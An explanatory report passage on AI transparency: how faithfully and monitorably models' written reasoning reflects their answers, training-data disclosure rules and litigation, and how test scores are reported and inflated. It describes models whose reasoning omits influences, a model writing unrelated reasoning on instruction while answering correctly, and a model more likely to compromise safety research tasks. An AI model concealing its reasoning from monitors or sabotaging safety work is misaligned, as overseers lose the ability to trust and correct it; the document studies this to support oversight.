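Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis 50% of the time when it has the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. R is then (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5, or 20%. If only 2% of the model's written explanations mention sex as a factor, they reflect at most a tenth of its influence.

In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which reasoning was necessary, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either. A patient's sex may be good evidence in a diagnosis, so using it was not misbehaviour, but a doctor who read the explanation would not have learned that it had affected the answer.

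Bürger and colleagues suggest this can happen because a model might need to write down a conversion of laboratory values, while the patient's sex affects the answer by a separate route that needs no written steps. They expect monitoring of written reasoning to become reliable when the behaviour being monitored takes many consecutive steps. If so, it should expose an elaborate plan more reliably than a subtle bias, although they have not yet shown this.

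### Whether newer models are easier to read

A safety team may only need to notice when something is wrong, not explain it completely. Researchers call the ability to do this monitorability. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measured it at OpenAI by having a second model read a transcript and answer a question about it, such as whether the first model had cheated on a coding task. Their score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

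The early results were encouraging. Monitors generally did better when models wrote more, and those that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions. In March 2026 the company also found that models were bad at following instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In its summary, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026), the company took this as a sign that models would also be bad at disguising their reasoning.

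Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) undercut that reassurance. In reasoning of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens (fragments of words), GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, testers asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Its written reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, but it still answered correctly.

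Astra's reasoning was also less informative than Sol's even when nobody had asked it to be. At most lengths, monitors did worse on average when reading Astra's reasoning than when reading Sol's. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so. Much of the gap closed when the company compared texts of equal length, but it persisted in some tests. In a set of health questions that involved a patient's opinion, the added information shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. However, Astra's final answers in that set cited the information more often than Sol's did. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside innocent-looking text.

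Outside testing supports this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute found Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models it had tested before could solve only problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

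The evidence from other companies is less clear. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Google DeepMind considers its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, but less in more powerful models. Each company measures this differently, so nobody can tell from the published figures whose models are easiest to read.

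In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers found that models which predict text better after pre-training can also do more without writing down their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. If they are right, this trend looks difficult to reverse, because developers make written reasoning less useful for monitoring by improving their models.

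Architecture also affects how much of a model's reasoning developers can read. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) described reports that part of Astra's network repeats its computation internally, so that some reasoning never becomes text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. The November study, which he co-authored, lists some architectural changes among the things that improve reasoning without text, which is consistent with his reply. Several critics worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the idea further.

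Optimists reply that developers can train for readability. Directly punishing suspicious thoughts is risky, because a model may learn to omit the thoughts and keep the behaviour. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that instead rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, and uses no monitor during training. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made worse. This is promising, but those were research models, and text can predict an answer well without describing what caused it.

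### Who can check the explanation

How much of this an outsider can check depends on what the developer lets them see. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, and the table shows who normally has each.

| What the outsider sees | What the outsider can do with it | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and internal activity | Trace features and test them by changing them | Anyone, for open-weight models; otherwise the developer and any auditor it admits |
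| Raw written reasoning | Repeat tests of faithfulness and monitorability | The same groups |
| A summary of the reasoning | Look for obvious problems | Customers, if the developer provides one |
| The explanation in the final answer | Compare it with the model's behaviour on many questions | Any user |

A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out the hesitation and backtracking that a monitor would need, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Companies have reason to withhold the original reasoning, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving it only to qualified outsiders, as several developers have already done for METR. They argue that nobody else can reproduce a company's scores without the original reasoning. Guan, Wang and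 colleagues (2026) have released most of the datasets from OpenAI's tests and the code for the score, but outsiders can't apply them to Astra's reasoning without access to it.

Outsiders have done much more with open-weight models. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) added an open library for training the imitation networks, and it cites a replication by the company Goodfire on a simple, already known mechanism. The experiments by Li and Bürger and their colleagues also used open-weight models. So outsiders can run the methods, and have found limits missing from the developers' own papers. But they cannot use a graph of a small open model to confirm Anthropic's claims about Claude's internal workings.

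Access to a model's reasoning doesn't guarantee that a reader can judge it. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, DeepSeek-14B's reasoning, its answer and the correct answer, and asked how good the analysis was. The jury was 42% accurate, while a rule that called every analysis correct was 53% accurate. Across three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it unanimously accepted a claim about a memory error that could not have happened as described. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well on the same material, so it contained enough information for a sufficiently careful reader to judge the analyses.

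### Secrecy, ignorance and design

Open-weight models offer a rough way to separate the two kinds of opacity. Anyone can inspect their weights and read all their reasoning, yet researchers could not find the mechanism behind a simple change of answer. This suggests that the developer of a leading model shares most of outsiders' ignorance about why it gives a particular answer.

Much more of the opacity of written reasoning is the developer's choice, because the developer has the text and decides who may read it. The developer also knows how the network is built, yet experts debating Astra's design in September had to rely on press reports that OpenAI has not fully confirmed. Davies and Bearman looked for five kinds of information about monitorability in the publications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No company reported all five, but at least one company reported each kind, so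 the gaps are hard to blame on technical difficulty. The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also asks developers to report how a model's ability to work without written reasoning grows as its text prediction improves, which OpenAI has already done.

Developers are also responsible for some of their own ignorance. A company that adopts a more efficient design, knowing that the model will write down less of its reasoning, accepts that it will understand that model less well. OpenAI states in the Astra system card that it will not let monitoring degrade beyond a limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate that its models are aligned. It released Astra after measuring a decline in monitoring, and the card does not give a figure for the limit.

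## What disclosure about training data would have to contain

A developer can know what it trained its model on, because it gathered the data, even if it does not know why the model gave a particular answer. Yet Wan and colleagues found that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about.

How much a company would have to disclose depends on who is asking. A novelist wants to know whether one book is in the data, and a researcher who wrote a test wants to know whether its questions are. Someone worried about biological weapons wants to know what the filters failed to remove.

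A developer could offer a narrative, a written account of where the data came from and what the company did to it. It could list the top domains, the websites that supplied the most material. It could run a searchable index, where anyone can enter a title or a passage and learn whether it is in the data. Or it could open the data itself, in full or as a random sample. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches common questions to the least disclosure that would answer them, and the table largely follows its answers.

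| Question | Least detail that answers it | How an outsider could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer scrape my website? | A list of top domains for a large site; an index for a small one | Server logs, if the crawler identifies itself |
| Is my book, picture or personal information in the data? | A searchable index | Only with the data |
| Did the developer have a licence? | A narrative that names sources and licences | Contracts, or complaints from owners |
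| Were test questions in the data? | A searchable index | Only with the data, though odd test results can be a clue |
| What did the filters remove? | A narrative | The filtering code |
| What did the filters miss? | A sample of the data, or all of it | The same |
| Who labelled the data, and for what pay? | A narrative | Payment records, or complaints from workers |

A searchable index is technically possible even for very large datasets. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data, released OLMoTrace, a tool that matches a model's output against trillions of tokens of that data within seconds. A company that keeps its data secret could run a similar search and return only "yes" or "no", though Shen and colleagues warn that this would be costly and might reveal something about how the company trains its models. A match is also hard to define, because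 a search for exact wording would miss a translation of the novel or a copy with enough typing errors. A novelist who gets a "no" has to trust it unless someone inspects the data or the developer can supply a cryptographic proof.

### The European template and California's AB 2013

Two laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form they must fill in. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets but doesn't prescribe a form.

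| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones; a general description of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | No separate item |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licensing deals, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video | Whether it bought or licensed datasets |
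| Other private datasets | Names only if already public; otherwise a general description | No separate item |
| Size and type | One of three bands for each type of content, with a description | Number of data points, in general ranges, and their types |
| Copyright | Steps taken to respect owners' opt-outs | Whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent |
| Personal data | Whether the developer used chats with its models or data from its other products | Whether the data includes personal or aggregate consumer information |
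| Synthetic data | Which models produced it | Whether the developer used it |
| Filtering | Steps taken to remove illegal content | Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose |
| Dates | Latest date of collection | Period of collection, whether it continues, and date of first use |
| Human labelling | A description, under "other sources" | No separate item |
| Purpose | No separate item | How the datasets serve the system's purpose |

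Both laws ask for narratives, and the EU adds a list of domains. Neither requires an index, so neither gives the novelist an answer.

The European template is also vague about dataset size. Its middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the largest dataset in it can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future, whose proposals had influenced the template, criticizes the Commission for accepting such ranges instead of precise figures.

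A developer has to list only the biggest 10% of the domains it scraped, so a company that scraped 20 million would name 2 million. The other 18 million would include most personal blogs and artists' portfolios, whose owners have the fewest other ways to find out whether their work was used. Smaller companies need to list only 5% of domains or 1,000 of them, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell owners of unlisted sites, on request, whether they used the material. The list also covers only pages that the developer scraped or paid someone to scrape. A developer that took the same pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, can name the archive instead.

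Developers have to disclose the least about licensed data, since the owners signed the contracts and already know their work was used. This makes sense for copyright but doesn't help readers who want to know what the model learned from. Neither law covers safety in much detail. Most writing about pathogens is legal, so a developer need not say in its European summary whether it filtered this material. In its Californian summary, it should mention the filtering but need not estimate how much got through, one of the figures Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have.

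### What the published summaries reveal

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for European summaries in January 2026 and found four, none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored these and a similar document from Microsoft. They divided the template into 242 items, gave each a full point, half a point or nothing, and weighted the important ones more heavily. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result.

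The best disclosure came from the Swiss AI Initiative, for its Apertus models. The Initiative filled in every field and stated where one did not apply. Its disclosure scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, meaning whether people could act on the information. Microsoft's disclosure for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. In the field on whether the developer used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It left out the section on user data.

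A summary can score high and still reveal little. Bria AI, which makes an image model, scored 87% and 95%, but it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. A photographer could read Bria's whole summary without learning whether her pictures were in the data.

The large developers began publishing later. In August, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most summaries earned about a C for transparency and less for usefulness. It comes from the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which two of the three scorers belong. According to the lab, no provider had said which websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most named Common Crawl without saying which of its dated versions they had used, so nobody could look up the pages. Mistral did not name its crawlers,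 and site owners need those names to block them. Google covered a family of models with one document, while Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate ones that showed differences between models. But Anthropic used phrases such as "some data was collected up to" a given date, which leaves the rest of the data undated.

The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries. OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a C and a D+. The best grades mostly go to open projects such as Apertus and the French company Pleias. The list also names 46 models that should have a summary, according to a preliminary analysis, but for which the lab could find none. They include recent models from IBM and Writer, two of the three companies that did best in the Transparency Index. The summaries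 may exist, since the lab complains that they are very hard to find. If they don't, even companies that answer researchers' questionnaires in detail have failed to meet a legal duty to publish far less information.

### Enforcement, and xAI's lawsuit

The Commission has been able to enforce the European rule since August 2, 2026, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It may check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works are in the data.

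Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had published no summary, how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores such a request gets another, and then risks a fine for not replying.

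California's law, AB 2013, has much weaker enforcement. Shen and colleagues point out that it names no agency to enforce it. The state's attorney general would probably have to use a general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose itself cost them money, and they cannot collect penalties.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak, in breach of the US Constitution. A federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. As the law firm behind Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses, this did not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

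xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In May it asked that court to overturn the ruling, which it called "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the required facts help consumers choose between products and are therefore "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) carries the statement). The label matters because US courts let governments compel factual statements about products more readily than other speech. Unless the appeals court decides otherwise, AB 2013 stays in force.

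### What inspectors found in open datasets

Researchers have examined several datasets that their makers published in full, and found things that an honest summary would not have mentioned.

LAION-5B is a list of links to nearly six billion captioned images from the web, which a German nonprofit released in 2022. Stability AI used part of it to train its image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries that he suspected led to images of child sexual abuse. He had compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of the matches. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version the next year. LAION had filtered the original but had not known what remained, so it could truthfully have published a summary that mentioned only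 public web images and its steps to remove illegal content.

Filters can remove some groups' writing more than others'. Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a cleaned copy of part of the web that Google made for training language models. Google had removed every page containing a word from a list of offensive terms. Dodge's team estimated that this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6% of those in White American English. They also found test material in the data, including nearly a quarter of the reference answers for one test. Someone reading only a summary would have learned that Google removed offensive language, but not about the disparity or the test material.

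A narrative account of training data can be wrong even about licences. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2023) traced the origins of more than 1,800 datasets used to fine-tune language models. The popular sites that host them listed no licence for about 70%, and often listed the wrong one for the rest. A developer that relied on those listings could report its licences in good faith and still mislead readers.

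### Testing for a document without the data

When a developer keeps its data secret, outsiders can try to infer from the model whether a document was in it. Researchers call this membership inference. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and it tends to assign higher ones to text it has trained on. For a document of n tokens, the usual measure is the average surprise:

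L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

L is about 0.69 if the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, and about 2.3 if it typically gives it 0.1. A low L suggests that the model has seen the text, but a nursery rhyme or a standard legal clause would also have a low L. Testers therefore compare the document with similar texts that they believe were not in the training data.

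Tests for whether a particular document was in the training data perform poorly on large language models. Michael Duan and colleagues (2024) tried several on models whose training data is public, so that they could check the answers, and most did barely better than guessing. A model usually trains on each document only once or a few times, so each has little effect on it, and documents outside the training data often overlap heavily with documents inside it.

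Some earlier, more impressive results came from a flaw in the experiments. The texts from outside the training data were newer than the texts from inside it, so the tests were partly detecting dates. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr (2024) showed that simple classifiers could beat the published methods on the same texts without using the model.

A weak test of whether a document was used in training is especially misleading when most documents were not. Suppose a developer trained on 100 of 1,000 novels, and a test flags 60% of those 100 and 40% of the other 900. It flags 60 novels that were used and 360 that were not, so only 14% of the 420 flagged novels were in the training data.

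Authors who prepare in advance can get better evidence. An author can generate 1,000 random strings, hide one in a web page and keep the rest private. If a later model assigns the published string a higher probability than any of the others, the odds of that happening by chance are one in a thousand. This doesn't help with work already online, and a developer's filters may remove the string.

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, that is also strong evidence that it was trained on the text. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Shorter matches are less conclusive. Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models completed passages word for word that were not in their training data. A failure to reproduce a book does not show that the model wasn't trained on it,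 because models cannot reproduce most of their training text. Developers of closed models can also block long quotations and withhold the probabilities, so these methods work worst on closed models, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

### What copyright cases brought out

Courts can order companies to hand over information that outsiders cannot infer. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery.

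*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit brought by authors, established that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from online collections. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books could be lawful fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million works. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, court filings included internal messages in which Meta's staff discussed downloading pirated books, and one message recorded approval after the question was referred to "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. Meta won on fair use, also in June 2025, largely because the judge thought the plaintiffs had argued their case badly.

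A European summary might have named the pirate collections, if they were large enough to require listing and the developer was willing to incriminate itself, but it would not have included the messages. The AI Accountability Lab found that the summaries it read named none of the data sources in current lawsuits over AI training.

Discovery is slow and narrow, however. Lawyers for the *New York Times* had to search OpenAI's data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, after the newspaper and its fellow plaintiffs had spent more than 150 hours searching, the lawyers reported that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the results. Confidentiality orders keep much of what lawyers see from the public, and a settlement usually ends the search.

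The *Bartz* settlement produced something close to a searchable index, a public list where authors could look up their books. But the list covers books that Anthropic downloaded, so an author who finds her book there still can't tell which models, if any, were trained on it.

### Trade secrets and legal exposure

Developers object that their choice of data is one of the main things that distinguish their models. xAI's complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". Supporters of the law, AB 2013, reply that it doesn't require companies to hand over datasets or code. A brief summarised in the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) adds that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business.

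That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a company that complies with a vague law by publishing vague statements has not tested whether detailed ones would hurt it. The objection is strongest for the proportions in which a developer mixes its sources, and the European template leaves those out. A full list of domains might also reveal a source that a rival had missed. A rival would probably gain much less from learning that one novelist's book was in the data, though a developer that let people search for individual works would have to limit the number of searches to stop competitors from mapping the whole collection.

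Legal exposure probably explains more of the silence. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally break a disclosure law when obeying it would help copyright owners sue. California's penalties support this argument, since it would take 600,000 violations at the maximum penalty to equal Anthropic's settlement. Europe's fines are large enough to change that calculation if the Commission imposes them. The risk of lawsuits is a poor justification for secrecy, because the AI Act requires summaries partly so that copyright owners can enforce their rights. But a developer that discloses fully will attract lawsuits that a less open rival avoids.

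### What the data cannot show

Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues argue in *Auditing AI* that access to training data would not let an auditor check that a system meets a standard. In their example, developers could build either a discriminatory hiring program or a fair one from the same records, depending on how they used them. Shen and colleagues note that a developer can correct for unbalanced data by giving some examples more weight, so representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. Similarly, two models could learn dangerous knowledge from the same biology papers, but post-training might make only one of them refuse to discuss it.

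Anyone who wants to know how a model behaves therefore has to test it. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues still see uses for the training data. It shows how carefully a company works, and a person contesting a decision can point to flaws in the data. Training data also affects how far anyone can trust the tests, because a model that has trained on the questions may score well from memory. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

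## What disclosure about tests and behaviour would have to contain

Test scores can mislead for many reasons besides overlap with the training data. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had scored 59% on a test about fixing problems in virology experiments, the same as an earlier model, o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) explains that OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder version that asks for every correct answer, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers also needed to know that the easier format might not show a difference between the two models.

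### What has to accompany a score

| Detail | What a reader cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether the company tested the model it sells |
| Safeguards on or off | Whether a low score means that the model lacks the knowledge or that a filter blocked it |
| Tools and prompts | Whether the model could search the web or run code, and whether better instructions would have helped |
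| Computing budget | Whether the model would have done better with more time to reason |
| Number of attempts | Whether the model succeeds reliably or succeeded once |
| Human baseline | Whether an expert would have done better or worse |
| Uncertainty | Whether the gap between two models is more than luck |
| Who ran the test | Whether the tester had a stake in the result |
| Results left out | Whether the published score is typical or the best of many |

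Most of these details appear in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, or in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED).

The number of attempts can greatly change a result. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its tries, and each try is independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are accurate, but the 89% matters more for an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise success, and the 20% for a customer who will use the first answer.

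Luck can have a large effect on scores in small tests. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On other questions of the same kind, its score could plausibly be from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of bioweapons knowledge with only 33 questions. By the same method, a model that answered 20 of those correctly would have a plausible range of 44% to 75%.

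An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. One model might always answer the same 80% of questions correctly, while another has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. They would get the same average, but a user could learn which tasks to give the first model and would have to check everything the second one did. In comments on draft testing guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, researchers at Princeton University made a related point. They argued that testers should measure reliability as well as accuracy.

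Without a human baseline, readers may not know whether a score is alarming. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its scores on six chemical and biological tests with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that the model had improved. Reed and colleagues compared its scores with those of human experts, taken from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of those three.

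Even a well-documented score supports only a limited claim. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They concluded that a high score is good evidence that a model can answer such questions, weaker evidence that it has specialist knowledge across the sciences, and very little evidence of general graduate-level reasoning. Some companies have presented high scores as evidence of that general reasoning.

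Developers have good reasons to keep some details private, including the risk that published questions end up in the next model's training data. But even when a dataset is secret, ISED recommends describing how testers built and checked it. Reed and colleagues point out that a company can publish one sample question, with dangerous parts blacked out, and keep the rest private. Under STREAM, a company can still get credit for a sensitive detail it withholds if an outside party vouches for that detail.

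### How choosing the best result inflates it

Suppose a company makes 27 equally good versions of a model and tests each one. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of the scores fall within 10 points of the true value. The average of all 27 scores would be about right, but the company publishes only the highest.

The expected value of the highest of n such scores is

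true score + m(n) × 10

where m(n) is the average maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For 27 draws, m is about 2.0, so the published version looks about 20 points better than it is. The inflation would be about 6 points with two versions, 15 with ten and 22 with fifty. Nobody has to falsify anything, and a reader who sees only the winning score has no way to detect the problem.

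The number 27 comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, using a formula in which the chance that model A beats model B depends on the gap between them:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

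By this formula, a model with a 20-point lead over another would win about 53% of the contests between them. Leading models are often separated by fewer than 20 points.

The researchers assembled records of two million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected a sample of contests between January and March 2025 and identified the makers of unreleased models in it, partly by asking the models about their identity. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and Google had 10. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they abandoned. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site.

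To see how much luck could matter, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but such noise makes the highest of many scores too high. The margins were roughly 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 11 points, close to the 10 in the example above.

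The operators had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulation. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It added that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could test models this way if there was capacity, and that it publishes scores only for publicly available models.

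New votes reduce the effect of a lucky start. If a version starts with a lucky 20 points from 2,000 votes and the site pools old votes with new ones, the excess falls to about 10 points after 2,000 new votes and to 5 after 6,000. LMArena promised to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if the model's developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought LMArena's first replies skipped the main issue, that companies could submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the highest scorer.

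Meta had also reached second place with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled because the model they could get did not seem that good. The site later added the version Meta had released, which entered in 32nd place.

The same selection can happen inside a company, where it is harder to correct because no new votes come in to change a score on a fixed set of questions. Testers also try different prompts and settings as they go. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A company could instead choose its best version or prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another.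 An outsider would need the full list of runs to confirm that the company had done either.

### What recent system cards leave out

Reed and colleagues used the STREAM checklist to compare three reports from spring 2025, for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers usually judged each test separately, and the companies could comment on the results. Of the 23 criteria that applied, at least one report fully met 8, and at least one partly met another 8. No report met the other 7. None included a sample question, fully described how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated what result would have changed the company's conclusion. On the best-documented test in each report, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. These reports were among the most detailed at the time, and the companies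 could have fixed many of the omissions by copying what the others did.

System cards have since grown longer, but they are still hard to compare. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 cards totalling about 476,000 words and found that companies often report different tests, or run the same test with different tools, subsets of questions or amounts of reasoning.

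*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research centre Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results reported for the two Claude models, because those results depended on Anthropic's internal software, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. The reviewers found similar problems at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about competitors' results and about test questions in its training data. They mainly criticized the card's emphasis. It included a finding from the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but placed it under a reassuring headline. This is better than omitting the finding, since a patient reader could still find it, but few people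 will read all 200 pages.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure whether outsiders could repeat published tests. It combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models in one database. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring method, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to run the test again. These settings were the maximum length of the answer, the temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing words) and, for tests in which a model acts over many steps, the plan and limits. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result for the same model and test, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' contained none.

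Nobody reran the results, so the 96.5% figure does not show how many are wrong. A setting missing from the database might also appear in a document. Still, readers have little other evidence, because only one party reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and test. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Different settings or chance could explain many of those differences, but readers usually cannot tell whether they do.

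Developers release some models without publishing any test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Nine leading Chinese companies had released 857 models since 2021. They had published safety results specific to the model for 31 of them, and for nine of those 31 they had done so by launch. The companies may have run tests privately. American companies have also released models without documentation at launch. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available but Google had still not published a model card for it, and Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* notes that OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1.

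A model's card may also contain little information about the agents that developers build on the model. These agents use tools and act with less supervision. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only 4 of the 30 agents in one index had their own cards.

Developers disclose least about subjects they do not regard as urgent. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. Developers reported little on social effects, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they cannot measure a developer's electricity use or what it pays content moderators. Developers told the researchers that they give disclosures about social effects low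 priority unless customers ask for them or rules require them.

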